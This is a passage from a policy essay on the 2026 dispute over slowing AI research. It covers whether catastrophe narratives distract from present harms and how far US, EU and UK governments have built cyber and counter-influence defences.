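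The effect on defence also depends on which research slows down. Hendrycks's plan would stop the largest training runs but allow work on making existing models more secure. OpenAI's safety cases would delay only the runs that OpenAI expects to raise ability significantly. Either approach could allow developers to build defensive tools on older models. A general limit on AI research would prevent that, but hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute asked for one.

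### Misuse as an argument for something else

Toner has complained that people sometimes argue from misuse when they are really worried about losing control of AI. The two dangers call for different policies. If a legislature limited training in order to stop ransomware, voters could fairly judge the limit by whether ransomware declined. Ransomware probably wouldn't decline much, since the gangs already have the models they need, and the limit might then lose support even if it was reducing some other danger.

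The charge does not fit Amodei's September essay, in which he openly says he is worried about control. Some newspapers confused this worry with fear of misuse. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) attributed his proposal to "mounting fears of misuse", though neither of the two reasons he gave was misuse by criminals.

The July statement is a better example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, criticised its phrase about addressing "emerging risks". He suspected that ordinary readers would think of models breaking into companies, while many signatories had something much worse in mind. He also objected that mentioning security measures makes the problem sound easier than it is. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people who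 disagree about the danger all sign.

That is a normal way to build a coalition, but its members may disagree about what would be enough. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, supported the statement on the ground that AI models had hacked real organisations, and called for mandatory rules covering national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)). Someone with his concerns might be satisfied once companies isolated their tests properly, but Soares plainly would not be.

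### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of people like Soares often complain that their dramatic warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. If they are right, the campaign for a slowdown could weaken defence even if no slowdown happened, because voters and politicians would care less about scams and fake news.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some about its benefits.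 They were then asked how much various risks worried them.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so worrying about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about another. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, and the sample is large enough that a substantial distraction effect would probably have shown up. However, participants read only a few headlines, and months of coverage could affect people differently. The experiments are weaker evidence about governments, because it is harder for a legislature to write two laws at once than for a person to worry about two things. A committee that spends months on the risks of self-improving AI may have no time left for payment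 fraud. Testing this would require records of hearings, bills and budgets.

In its September post, OpenAI called for federal rules on the most advanced models and endorsed four bills that California's legislature had passed. The bills covered independent assessments of AI, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. In this small example, legislators evidently addressed a present harm, harm to children, as well as more distant ones, but none of the four bills was mainly about fraud, propaganda or the security of small organisations.

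### Whether governments are building the defences

Supporters of the strong claim say society should invest in resilience instead of limiting research, while supporters of a slowdown say it would give society time to prepare. Both approaches depend on someone building resilience and making preparations, and Bengio and colleagues describe the efforts so far as uneven and largely untested.

The United States weakened some of its defences in 2025. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 over the year. The White House also proposed to cut CISA's next budget by $491 million, or about a sixth, and accused the agency of straying into censorship. Some of those who left had worked on election disinformation, so the loss to network defence was smaller than the total. But with nearly a third of its staff gone, CISA will have trouble helping thousands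 of hospitals and water companies to patch faster.

Small public bodies lost other help in September 2025, when CISA stopped funding a centre that had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring. The centre then began to charge for membership. A separate federal programme provided about $1 billion for state and local cybersecurity over four years, but only $92 million of that was for the last year, 2025. Split equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, including school districts, the 2025 money would have come to about $1,000 each, far too little to hire a technician.

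The government also closed most of the units that tracked foreign influence operations. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, saying it had cost more than $50 million a year and helped to censor Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

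Officials who feared censorship could have barred these units from discussing Americans' posts while letting them keep tracking foreign agencies. Closing the units ended both activities. Platforms can still find false accounts themselves, but they cannot read intercepted messages or question informants. Changing the pace of AI research would not restore those sources.

The European Union has been adding defences on a modest scale. In January 2025 the European Commission published a plan to improve the security of hospitals, and later that year it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency €36 million over three years for a reserve of private specialists who can respond to major incidents. That is about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states, which could pay for help after a few serious attacks but not for replacing old hospital equipment. In November 2025 the Commission announced a European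 Centre for Democratic Resilience to pool what member states know about influence operations, while the United States was giving up similar work.

In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that independent assessments of 58 critical government systems had found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

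The government has since responded with more than £210 million for the security of public services and introduced a bill that would impose security duties on companies that run computer systems for other organisations. It makes sense to start with these companies because a breach at one can expose all its clients, as happened in Japan in 2026.

Staff and equipment take years to replace, however. In January 2022 the British government set a target to significantly harden its most important functions against cyberattack by 2025, but auditors found it would miss the deadline. Even with its wealth and a published plan, Britain needed more than three years for this work, while Amodei hopes a slowdown would gain one or two years.
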